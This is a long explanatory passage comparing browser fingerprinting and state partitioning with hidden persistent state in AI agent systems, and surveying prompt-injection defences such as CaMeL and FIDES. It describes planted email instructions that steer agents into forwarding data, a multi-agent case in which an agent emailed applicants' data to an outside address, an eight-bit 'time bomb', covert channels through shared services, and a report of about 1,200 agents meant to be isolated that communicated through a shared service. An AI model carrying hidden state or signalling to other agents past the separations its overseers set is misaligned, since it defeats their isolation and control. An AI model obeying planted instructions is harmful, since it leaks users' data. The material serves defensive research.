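An agent system may also hold several copies of the same information. For example, the accountant's rule about rounding halves up survived in a comment in prices.py after the user closed the session. The rule might also be in the agent's memory file, a compaction summary and a retrieval index. If the accountant later withdraws the rule, the user might delete it from the memory file and think it is gone. In the next session, the agent opens prices.py, reads the comment and adds the rule to its memory file again as a useful fact about the project.

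This is an inference from how agents read and write text, and the evidence supports only parts of it. Inspect's default setting creates a second copy before compaction. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested stored planted text, and Wang's agents passed such text on. Neither experiment tested whether a fact returns after someone deletes one of its copies.

An agent has no fixed routine that checks every store, so a surviving copy matters only if the agent reads it and writes the information somewhere else. Suppose, for illustration, that three copies remain after the user edits the memory file, and that each independently has a 10% chance in every session of leading the agent to restore the entry. The entry would return in the next session with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and within ten sessions with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. Even a low chance per session can therefore make restoration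 likely in a project that runs for months.

An agent may also restore a deleted instruction in different words, whereas a tracker has to restore an identifier exactly, because a changed value would point to a different browser. For example, if the deleted line was "round halves up", the agent could write "always round .5 upwards", which would have the same effect on its code. A user who searched the project for the deleted wording would not find the new line.

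## How trackers recognised browsers without storing anything

Clearing all the data stored in a browser doesn't change the user's screen, fonts, graphics hardware or language settings. A website can read these traits and combine them into a fingerprint, which may be distinctive enough for the site to recognise the browser on its next visit.

### How a site reads a fingerprint

Every request includes headers that give the browser's name and version, the operating system and the user's preferred languages. The connection also reveals a network address. To learn more, the page runs a script that queries the browser and sends the results to a server.

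*Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018) describes how such a script finds out which fonts a computer has. The script has the browser display text in a particular font and measures the space it takes up. If the font is missing, the browser substitutes another, which usually changes the measurements. The script in the study tried 66 fonts and compared each with three substitutes, because two different fonts can have identical dimensions. It also used canvas fingerprinting, in which it had the browser draw a picture containing text, emoji, curves and transparent shapes. The same drawing instructions produce slightly different pixels on different computers, so the picture is another trait that the script can use to recognise a browser.

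Fingerprinting is hard to count because sites also have ordinary reasons to ask for some of these traits, such as fitting a page to the screen. *Beyond Cookie Monster Amnesia* (Al-Fannah, Li and Mitchell, 2019) covered 10,000 popular websites and concluded that about 69% were potentially involved in fingerprinting. That figure includes any site that made the browser send at least one of 17 traits, so it probably includes many sites that never combine traits to recognise anyone.

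### How much a trait reveals

A trait that most browsers share says little about which browser it is, and a rare one says a lot. If p is the share of browsers with the trait, the identifying information in bits is

I = −log₂(p)

Each bit of identifying information halves the number of browsers that could be the one a tracker is seeing. A trait found in half of all browsers gives 1 bit, and a trait found in 1 of 1,024 gives 10 bits.

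Adding up the bits of several traits gives the right total only if the traits are independent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, illustrates this with birthdays. Knowing someone's star sign gives 3.58 bits and knowing their birthday gives 8.51, but the star sign adds nothing for anyone who already knows the birthday. The correct total counts each trait only among the browsers that match the earlier ones:

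I(a, b, c) = −log₂ p(a) − log₂ p(b | a) − log₂ p(c | a, b)

Here p(b | a) is the share of browsers with trait a that also have trait b. The table gives an example with three traits and invented figures.

| Trait | Share of all browsers | Bits alone | Share among browsers matching the rows above | Bits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time zone | 1 in 8 | 3 | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| Language | 1 in 16 | 4 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
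| Font list | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 256 | 8 |
| Total | | 17 | | 13 |

The language is more common in its own time zone, and people who use it tend to have similar fonts. Adding the bits of identifying information from language, time zone and fonts as if they were independent gives an estimate that one browser in 131,072 matches all three, but the real figure is one in 8,192.

On average, correlated traits together give less identifying information than the sum of what each gives alone, but an odd combination can give more. *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (Eckersley, 2010) reports 378 browsers that identified themselves as iPhones but had Flash installed, which iPhones did not support. Their owners had probably disguised the browser's name, and the mismatch made the browsers more distinctive.

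Singling out one of eight billion people takes about 33 bits of information, since log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 32.9. Trackers usually need fewer because they only have to tell apart the browsers that visit their customers' sites. Telling apart a million browsers takes 20 bits. Eckersley estimated that 15 to 20 bits from the fingerprint would almost always be enough if the tracker also knew roughly which network the browser was on, because that rules out most other browsers.

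### Why later figures were lower

Eckersley collected browser fingerprints, each combining eight measurements, for about three weeks in early 2010 through Panopticlick, an EFF website that told visitors how identifiable their browsers were. Of 470,161 browsers, 83.6% had a fingerprint unique within the sample, as did 94.2% of those with Flash or Java. Plug-in lists were the most revealing trait, averaging 15.4 bits of identifying information, followed by fonts with 13.9.

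The complete fingerprint carried at least 18.1 bits on average among Eckersley's visitors. This is a lower bound because a sample of that size can show at most 18.8 bits, even if every browser is different. The visitors were not typical, since they had come to the site because they cared about privacy, and Eckersley considered the sample too biased to extrapolate from.

| Survey | Source of the browsers | Fingerprints | Unique in the sample |
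|---|---|---|---|
| Eckersley, 2010 | A website about fingerprinting | 470,161 | 83.6% |
| AmIUnique, 2014–2015 | A website about fingerprinting | 118,934 | 89.4% |
| Gómez-Boix and colleagues, 2016–2017 | Weather and news pages of a major French website | 2,067,942 | 33.6% |

The French survey found that 35.7% of desktop and laptop computers and 18.5% of mobile devices were unique. Part of the drop comes from the survey's size, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a match for any given device. Gómez-Boix and colleagues checked this by drawing samples the size of AmIUnique's. The unique share rose to 56% for computers and 29% for mobile devices, still far below earlier results such as the 81% AmIUnique had found for mobile devices.

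Much of the remaining difference comes from the audience. Among the French site's visitors, 98% had the same time zone, so that trait carried only 0.16 bits on average, compared with 3.04 in Eckersley's sample. How much a trait reveals depends on the site's other visitors as much as on the browser, so a French time zone would reveal far more on a Brazilian news site.

Browsers had also changed between the surveys, mainly by dropping plug-ins. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues recalculated their results as though every computer had the same plug-ins, the share of computers with a unique fingerprint fell from 35.7% to 16.5%. But changing one trait was often enough to make a shared fingerprint unique. They took computers that shared a fingerprint with more than 50 others and replaced one trait, such as the language list, with a value from another computer running the same browser. More than 85%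 of these computers then had a unique fingerprint.

### Fingerprints that change

A fingerprint is less stable than a cookie, because a browser update, a new font or a trip to another time zone can change it. Among Eckersley's returning visitors, 37.4% had more than one fingerprint, though some were probably experimenting with their settings to see the score change.

He then tried to connect new fingerprints to old ones with a simple rule. The rule looked for an earlier fingerprint that differed in only one of the eight measurements, and made a guess only if there was exactly one candidate. It found the right predecessor in 65% of cases, the wrong one in 0.56%, and made no guess in the rest. Its guesses were right 99.1% of the time.

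The fingerprints of later browsers also changed often. Fouad, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *My Cookie is a phoenix*, cite a study by Vastel and colleagues of 1,905 browsers, half of which changed their fingerprints in less than five days and 80% in less than ten. A tracker that relied on an exact match would soon lose most of these browsers.

### Restoring a cookie from a fingerprint

Cookies stay the same until somebody deletes them, while fingerprints survive deletion but change over time. A tracker can pair the two in a table on its server and use either one to restore or update the other. If a browser arrives without its cookie but with a known fingerprint, the tracker issues the old cookie again. If the cookie arrives with an unfamiliar fingerprint, the tracker updates the table. Suppose someone clears their cookies on Monday and updates their browser on Thursday, which can change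 its fingerprint. They remain recognisable if they visited a tracked site in between, because the tracker loses them only when both changes happen between two visits.

In March 2021, Fouad and colleagues searched the 30,000 most popular websites for cookies that came back after being deleted. They visited each site, erased the whole browser profile and visited again, so a cookie that returned with the same value could not have come from a stored copy. They also visited from a different computer to identify and discard cookies that were the same for everyone. This left 5,144 of the 428,196 cookies.

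To learn which traits these cookies depended on, the researchers altered one trait at a time and checked whether the cookie's value changed. They made 11 visits for each of eight traits, and 11 more with nothing altered, because some cookies change for unrelated reasons. They tied 1,425 cookies on 1,150 sites (3.83%) to at least one trait.

The network address was the trait that most often mattered. It affected 672 of the cookies, and for 366 of them it was the only one of the eight traits that had an effect, so many of these trackers did not need an elaborate fingerprint. Vekaria and colleagues describe the 1,150 sites as a lower bound. Another 2,976 cookies returned to a clean browser without a detectable link to any of the eight traits, and some of those may have depended on traits the researchers did not test.

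### Content that an agent would produce again

Clearing a browser doesn't change its traits, so a tracker that computes an identifier from them gets the same one again. Deleted content can return in an agent system for the same reason. If a user deletes a note the model wrote, and the model receives the same instructions, files and request in the next session, it may write the same note again even though no copy survived.

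The user could remove the accountant's rounding rule from the agent's memory file and delete the comment in prices.py, but the code would still round halves up. An agent that reads the code could work out the rule and save it to memory as a project convention. To get rid of the rule, the user has to change the code.

That example is an inference from how agents work, but G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a simple form of the effect. They asked models to "think of a food" and explain why it was interesting, made seven similar requests, and collected 50 separate answers to each. The sampling was random enough for the answers to differ, but on all eight requests the model that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, concentrated on far fewer topics than the version without it. Similarly, Dineen and colleagues' fresh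 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol favoured the same pairing of values and weather sentences without having interacted.

Deleted content that reappears is weak evidence that a store survived, because the model may have derived it again from the same inputs. It may not be a privacy failure either, since no information passes from the deleted session if a new session derives a fact from files it is allowed to read. But deleting the model's output will not prevent the content from reappearing. If the user wants it gone, someone has to change the inputs or use a different model.

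Re-derivation also makes checks less independent. A fresh call that reviews another call's work can make the same mistake for the same reason, even if it receives only the work itself, because both calls use the same model parameters. Emptying the context removes only the influence of earlier text.

### Identifying a model from its writing

Text also has traits that can show which model wrote it, without any deliberate encoding. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Shuffling the words within each answer barely reduced its accuracy, so much of the signal came from word choice.

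Rewriting weakens the signal more. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to identify which of eight models from different families had written a text, and it was right 81% of the time (*Every Model Leaves a Trace*). They then had a language model paraphrase every answer, trimmed the beginnings and ends, and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 56%, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy on the original text was between 61% and 72%, where guessing gives 50%.

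A classifier also does worse on material unlike its training examples. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.27% accuracy for its method when both the subject matter and the model version were new, nine percentage points better than the best earlier method.

Current models can identify which AI wrote a text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (December 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models a single text and asked which AI had written it, without listing candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, accuracy was at most 35%. The models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's and Qwen3.8's for GPT's, perhaps because developers had trained those models on the other companies'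 outputs.

### Whether a model recognises its own text

Self-recognition is the narrower ability of a model to identify a text as its own. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for such abilities, calls it "amnesic authorship attribution" because the model doesn't remember writing the text and must rely on regularities in it.

The evidence on whether models can recognise their own text has been contradictory. In early work summarised in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to pick out their own text, while Davidson and colleagues found that models simply chose whichever answer seemed best. The clearest negative result is in *Know Thyself?* (2025), for which Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues had ten models write short texts and then asked each model to name the author from a list of the ten. The models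 were right 10.3% of the time on one set of texts and 10.9% on the other, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts.

Bai and colleagues also asked each model directly whether it had written a text, and most nearly always answered no. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should not claim authorship without being certain, so a "no" may reflect caution as much as a failure to recognise its own writing.

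In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B could tell its own writing from people's in texts of one sentence. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries of news articles, and close to zero for summaries by people. But it was about as confident that it had written summaries produced by its base version. It gave a probability of 0.89 for text it had written in the role of a librarian, but only 0.05 for text it had written as a pirate. It seems to have recognised the style of its default assistant character, which is a good guide to authorship only when the author was using that style.

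A model can also react to its own text without reporting that it recognises it. G. and Lindsey measured models' uncertainty about each next word as an average of −log p, the same quantity used to measure a browser's traits. Each of five models was less uncertain when continuing its own answers than when continuing another model's. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. When asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer, Llama-3.1-70B often answered correctly, but it used a different internal mechanism to do so. Asking a model whether it recognises a text may therefore not show whether the text affects it.

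The results of Desai and colleagues make it likely that current models would recognise their own writing better than the models Bai and colleagues tested in 2025. A model that can identify Anthropic's writing and knows that Anthropic is its developer has most of the information it needs. This is still an inference, because naming a text's developer is a different task from saying "I wrote this". G. and Lindsey also did not test agents, whose contexts mix the model's own words with tool results and other people's files.

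Browser fingerprinting is meant to distinguish one browser from all the others, but even perfect self-recognition by style would not distinguish one copy of a model from another, because every copy has the same style. A model that finds its own writing in a shared folder could infer that some copy of itself had been there, but it could not identify the user or session from the style alone.

The user's writing is more like a browser fingerprint, because clearing an agent's memory does not change it. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 comments by people who had posted on Reddit more than 500 times in the previous year, and it named the right account for 69% of them. But a model can only name people whose writing it has seen in training, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not identify the writer of any of the 91 stories by unfamiliar authors.

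### How many bits it takes

A tracker needs a lot of information to distinguish one browser from all the others, but an agent may need only the answer to a yes-or-no question. For example, if a deployment agent releases software whenever an earlier session approved it, one bit carried over from that session is enough to determine whether the release happens. Salem and colleagues' time bomb used its eight bits to make a single decision.

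A partial defence is therefore more useful against fingerprinting than against hidden state in an agent's files. If a browser maker reduced the information in a fingerprint from 18 bits to 8, about 3,900 browsers in a million would share each fingerprint on average, and a tracker could not tell them apart without other clues. If an operator reduced the hidden capacity of an agent's files by the same amount, the remaining eight bits could still hold the time bomb's entire state.

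A carried bit has an effect only if the later call responds to it. In the time bomb, the system prompt or the fine-tuned parameters supplied the rule for responding. With self-recognition, the bit is whether the text is the model's own, and a rule may already exist. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text also tended to prefer it. This correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, but if it does, a model choosing between two drafts could favour its own even if nobody had planted a mark in either.

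## Separating state by site, user and task

Browsers can partition state, which means keeping what each tracker stores separate for every site the user visits. This stops trackers from finding the same identifier on different sites, without deleting anything. Operators can partition an agent's state too, but they first have to decide on the boundaries between compartments, which are less obvious than on the web.

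### Filing by the site in the address bar

Browsers used to file a cookie only under the server that owned it. If a newspaper and a shop both embedded content from tracker.example, the browser looked in the same place on both pages:

value = store[owner]

A partitioned browser adds the site in the address bar to the key:

value = store[site in the address bar, owner]

| Page the user opens | Value the tracker gets, filed by owner | Value the tracker gets, partitioned |
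|---|---|---|
| The newspaper | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| The shop | 7f3a | c902 |
| The newspaper, a week later | 7f3a | 7f3a |

The tracker can still count the newspaper's returning readers, because each reader's identifier there stays the same. But the identifiers 7f3a and c902 don't show that the newspaper's reader and the shop's customer are the same person.

Partitioning also breaks some features that people want. A social network's comment box on the newspaper's page needs the login cookie that the network set on its own site. A partitioned browser keeps that cookie in a separate compartment that the comment box can't read, so the reader appears to be logged out. Safari and Firefox let embedded content request access to its main store.

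Tor Browser, a version of Firefox that hides the user's network address by sending traffic through several relays, adopted this kind of partitioning early. Mozilla later added it to Firefox as an option and made it the default for third-party cookies in 2022. Safari has blocked all third-party cookies since March 2020.

In January 2020, Google announced that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies, as Safari does, and offer advertisers a set of replacements called the Privacy Sandbox. It began blocking the cookies for 1% of users in January 2024 but dropped the plan that July, as Meyer (2024) reports in *Google’s cookie plan crumbles after regulators and advertisers refuse to bite*. Chavez (2025) confirmed in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Chrome would continue to let users choose whether to allow third-party cookies.

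Google has since retired most of the Privacy Sandbox but kept CHIPS, which lets an embedded site ask for a partitioned cookie (CookieYes' *Is Google ending the Privacy Sandbox for Chrome?*). The site that sets the cookie chooses whether to partition it, and a tracker has little reason to. As of October 2026, Chrome users still decide whether to allow third-party cookies in ordinary browsing (Inferse's *Chrome Introduces New Privacy Settings*). Chrome's private windows block them by default.

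### Separate caches

A shared cache can reveal a user's history even if no tracker has written an identifier to it. If a page loads a file from another site unusually fast, the browser probably already had a copy, so the user has probably visited a page that uses the file.

Browsers now partition caches the way they partition cookies. Since late 2020, Chrome has stored each cached file under the site in the address bar, the site of the embedded frame that requested it, and the file's own address. The browser therefore downloads the same font again for each site that uses it. Google reported that the share of requests not served from the cache rose by about 3.6%, and that the browser downloaded about 4% more data.

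These drawbacks are small, and partitioning a cache doesn't log users out or take cookies away from advertisers. That is probably why Chrome partitions its caches but doesn't partition third-party cookies by default.

### Ways around the partition

A partition separates stored values, but trackers can carry an identifier across it in a link. When a reader clicks from the newspaper to the shop, the tracker's script on the newspaper's page adds 7f3a to the link's address. The tracker's script on the shop's page reads it from the address and stores it in the shop's compartment. The tracker can also briefly route the click through its own site. Its site is then the one in the address bar, so it can use its own main store. Vekaria and colleagues describe companies using redirects to exchange identifiers, and report that identifiers from first-party cookies have reached hundreds of third-party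 domains.

Partitioning by site also doesn't separate scripts on the same page. When the newspaper loads a tracker's script directly into its page, the script has the same access as the newspaper's own code and can read and write the newspaper's cookies. This is why Vekaria and colleagues consider browsing without third-party cookies today largely indistinguishable from browsing before browsers restricted them. With the server-side tracking that Böttger and colleagues studied, the browser may never contact the tracker, which leaves it no connection to block. The tracker then holds a separate identifier for each site, but it can connect two of them if the user types the same email address into both sites.

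*Pool-Party* (Snyder et al., 2023) showed that two sites can communicate through a browser without storing anything. Browsers limit the number of certain connections and background tasks, and all open pages share many of these limits. One page can use up all the available connections or leave some free, and a page from another site can find out which by trying to open one. Each attempt passes one bit. The paper found such channels in every popular browser. Sending an identifier took 0.6 seconds in Chrome and 7 seconds in Firefox and Tor Browser. In browsers based on Firefox, the channel also worked between ordinary and private windows.

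State can also leave the browser. Vekaria and colleagues report that trackers have begun to recover identifiers using apps on the same device. If a script on a page can pass the site's identifier to an app in which the user is logged in, the app's maker can link it to the user's name. Clearing the browser doesn't delete the app's copy.

### Revealing fewer traits

Partitioned storage doesn't protect against fingerprinting. Browser makers have responded by making browsers look alike or by making one browser look different to each site.

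Tor Browser goes furthest in making users look alike, with standard window sizes and the same reported settings for large groups of users. Safari hides fonts that users have installed, and Chrome sends a less detailed version number than it used to. These measures work only if the remaining traits also match, because one unusual trait is often enough to make an otherwise common fingerprint unique.

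Brave instead makes small random changes to traits such as the canvas picture, and uses different changes for each site and session. This in effect partitions the fingerprint, because the newspaper and the shop each get a consistent picture but not the same one. Neither approach hides the network address, the trait that mattered most often in the cookie-restoration study by Fouad and colleagues. Google had a feature, IP Protection, for hiding the address from some trackers, but CookieYes lists it among the technologies Google retired.

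### What should the key be for an agent?

In the formal model by Xie and colleagues, a scaffold retrieves text from everything that can outlast a session, which they write as p = Access(P). Partitioning restricts the search to items filed under a key k:

p = Access(Pₖ)

The difficulty is choosing k. A browser can read its key from the address bar, but an agent has no equivalent. The scaffold may have a record of which user is logged in, but someone has to specify where one task ends and another begins, or which sources deserve trust. The table lists the main options. Its entries are inferred from how agents work, not from tests.

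| Key | What it keeps apart | What can still cross | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | One person's state from another's | Everything among one user's own tasks | Knowledge that a team wants to share |
| Task | Work for different clients or projects | Everything among sessions on the same task | Preferences that should apply everywhere |
| Session | Each run from every other | Nothing, if the separation covers every carrier | Any work that continues the next day |
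| Trustworthiness of source | Instructions from material that may contain an attack | Whatever the rules allow through | Tasks in which the agent must act on outside material |

Any service with more than one customer needs at least a separate store for each user. Separate stores do not protect against instructions that arrive through a user's own email, the method Xu and colleagues used in their tests, because the text is saved in that same user's store.

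Separating state by task would limit the damage, but the boundaries between tasks are vague. Suppose the user with the price script asks for an invoice script next week. The accountant's rounding rule probably applies to both, but an agent that stores it under the first task will not find it when working on the second. If the user treats both scripts as one project, the agent will carry over everything else from the first script along with the rule. Letting the model decide which task a request belongs to would save the user trouble, but text planted in one task could then influence the decision.

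Separation by session is the easiest rule to define, but it is also the hardest to follow in practice. Applied strictly, it would have prevented the agent from opening prices.py on the second day. Most people who use coding agents want their files to persist, so a new session gives them a new conversation in the old workspace.

Keys can be combined, just as a browser combines the visited site with the data's owner. A scaffold might file memories under both the user and the project. But trustworthiness doesn't work well as a key, because a single task often needs both trusted and untrusted material. For example, an agent asked to summarise an untrusted email has to be allowed to read it. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs for agents that handle untrusted material, therefore let such material in but restrict what it can affect.

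### Prompt caches shared between customers

A prompt cache can leak information between customers when the provider chooses too broad a key. A reply begins sooner when the prompt starts with text that the provider has already processed and cached. If all customers share the cache, anyone can send a guess at the opening of someone else's prompt and learn from the delay whether a customer sent that text recently.

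Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and timed the response. They compared these times with those for entirely new prompts to see whether the second account was reusing work cached for the first.

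Researchers detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared at least one model's cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, the shared cache belonged to a model that turns text into numbers for search. The caches for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were shared only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation said.

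Gu and colleagues could use the leak to check a guess, but they had no practical way to reconstruct an unknown prompt word by word, because they could not reliably detect whether one more token matched and each attempt put their own guess into the cache, which spoiled further measurements. Someone who knew most of a standard form and wanted to test a few possible entries might have an easier time.

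The researchers told the providers what they had found in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, including ending cache sharing between organisations and updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the cache for its search model.

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. They expect this to keep much of the speed gained from caching, since different users' prompts rarely begin with the same long text. That is less certain when a company's application puts the same long instructions before every user's question. In that case, a cache shared within the organisation saves the most time, and its risk depends on whether the application's users should be able to learn anything about each other.

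The audit also found a small exception to the rule that cached computations don't affect answers. When OpenAI's search model used the cache, each number it returned differed from the uncached value by about 0.0001 or less. Gu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI stored the cached results with less precision. In principle, an earlier request could therefore alter the answer to a later one.

### When a gateway merges its customers

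Even a correct cache key can fail if it identifies the wrong party. OpenRouter, a gateway, gives its customers access to many providers through one account. By default it forwards their requests with its own credentials, so they all look to the provider like requests from a single organisation.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. When requests went directly to the providers, different accounts had separate caches. When two accounts went through OpenRouter, all three providers showed signs of sharing caches between the accounts.

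| Provider | Two accounts, contacting the provider directly | Two accounts, through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter, each with its own provider key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | Separate | Shared, on every request that reported a count of cached tokens | Separate |
| Fireworks | Separate | Shared, judging by response times | Separate |
| OpenAI | Separate | Shared on 4.8% of requests | Separate |

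The last column shows that the cause was the shared account, not the gateway's routing. The providers had partitioned their caches by organisation, but OpenRouter had put many customers into one organisation. Fahey suggests that gateways send a separate identifier for each customer and that providers add it to the cache key. He reported the problem to OpenRouter, which acknowledged it and asked for access to his code. He granted access but heard nothing further.

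When LiteLLM's router sent follow-up requests to the wrong organisation, users saw an error message. Users have no such prompt to complain about a merged cache, which works faster than separate ones.

### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL and FIDES defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to the accountant. The email contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer list to a stranger. An ordinary agent reads the email and decides what to do next in the same context, so it may follow the instruction.

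CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how they work together:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets a summary and sends it to the accountant.
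2. The interpreter runs the program and stores the email in a variable. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary into another variable.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from. Before it sends the summary, it checks the operator's policy, for example whether the accountant may read information from that email.

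The hidden instruction can still spoil the summary, because the quarantined model reads it. But the program has no step that forwards the customer list, and the email cannot add one. Untrusted data can at most determine which of the program's existing branches runs. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions.

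### FIDES labels every piece of data

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, lets the planning model decide on each step as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach a label to every piece of data, which records whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets a combined label, written with the symbol ⊔:

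trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ⊔ {Ben, Chloe, Dan} = {Ben, Chloe}

One untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read both ingredients may read the result. The context has a label as well. For the supplier's email, FIDES works as follows:

1. The email tool returns the message with the label "untrusted". The context, which so far holds only the user's request and the system's instructions, is trusted.
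2. Adding the message would make the context untrusted. FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks a quarantined model to summarise the variable. The summary goes into a new variable, also untrusted.
4. The planning model asks to send the summary to the accountant. FIDES checks the labels and allows it, because the decision to send and the choice of recipient both came from a trusted context. The policy permits untrusted text in the body of the message.

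Some tasks require the agent to know what a message says before it can choose the next step. The planning model may then read the variable, but this makes its context untrusted, and FIDES blocks any later action that requires a trusted context. A less drastic option is to ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the email requests a meeting. The answer is labeled as holding only one bit, and an operator may decide that one bit is safe enough to act on.

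One yes-or-no answer is too little to hold an instruction, but eight could supply the entire state of Salem and colleagues' time bomb. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built to stop planted instructions, labels each answer by its type but doesn't limit how many the planning model collects. An operator worried about accumulated state would have to set that limit separately. This is an inference from the design of FIDES.

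They also acknowledge that FIDES only controls where data goes directly. An outsider who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the data behind those choices. Preventing that would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret.

### Labels that have to outlast the session

A label protects a later session only if it stays with the data. In the formal version of FIDES, anything a tool writes to storage inherits a label from the action that wrote it. In the version Costa and colleagues tested, a wrapper around each tool assigned labels when the tool read the data.

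The difference could matter for leftovers. Suppose the rounding rule in prices.py had come from a stranger's email. The text is untrusted when the agent writes the comment. If the next day's scaffold labels everything in the user's workspace as trusted, the record of the comment's origin is lost, and the agent may treat it as the user's own instruction. Memory files that load into the system prompt would be more dangerous still, since both CaMeL and FIDES assume that the system prompt is trustworthy. The FIDES and CaMeL experiments described here did not test this across sessions.

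Peters-Gill and colleagues showed the same kind of loss between agents. They connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection: a coordinator, one that searched a database and one that sent messages. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague, and the database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator's planning model never saw that instruction. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

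Their remedy is to split each request into two parts, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter does not run a request if any of its instructions depend on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it passes to the next agent. Averaged over five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent was protected separately and never with the two-part requests. No attack succeeded against one of the models, GPT-5.5, even without protection, so the benchmark may be too easy to show how the strongest models would fare against a determined attacker.

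### What the protection costs

Labels and hidden variables make agents worse at their jobs. Costa and colleagues measured how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
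| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Under attack, the ordinary agent carried out 152 planted instructions, and neither agent with policy checks carried out any. With labels alone (second row), the agent can do little after it reads something untrusted, because its whole context then counts as untrusted. Hiding the untrusted material in variables restores some of what the agent can do.

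Many of the remaining failures are unavoidable under the policy. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a defence against planted instructions should prevent. Other failures came from the model mishandling variables, and a better model helped with those. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

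Peters-Gill and colleagues included newer models in their experiments with CaMeL, which used 112 industrial maintenance and operations tasks. Protecting each agent separately lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two-part requests lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest.

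*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. Many unprotected agents have to ask a person before they do anything consequential, and the benchmarks don't count those interruptions. Kolluri and colleagues counted them, using o3-mini on the AgentDojo tasks. The ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed and FIDES about 19, with similar completion rates. When nobody was available to give approval, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES 50.1%.

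They then built an agent on FIDES that takes the policies into account when planning, which raised the last figure to 59.1%. The agent can also ask the user to vouch for a document once. For an emailed to-do list with ten items, the user then gives one approval instead of approving ten actions separately. But if the user vouches for a document without reading it closely, the agent also treats any instructions planted in it as trusted.

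### Services behind separate conversations

These methods protect only the paths their designers thought to include. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared internal service that was not designed to keep its users apart.

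Separate conversations do not separate state when they share a service. Even if each conversation has its own history, memory and files, one agent's actions may change what another agent finds when it uses the service. This can happen even if the service stores no messages. Extending the browser findings in *Pool-Party* to agents suggests that a shared limit on requests could be enough, since one agent could use up the allowance and another could notice the delay. Such a channel would be slow and noisy on a busy system.

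An operator can give each agent its own copy of a service, as browsers do with caches, or have the service label each entry with the agent that wrote it and check that label on every read. Both require extra storage and repeated work. If a service allows neither, the operator can give agents read-only access, but this works only if reading leaves no trace that other agents can see. It doesn't work for a prompt cache, because every request that looks something up also adds an entry.

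## Deleting and rewriting stored state

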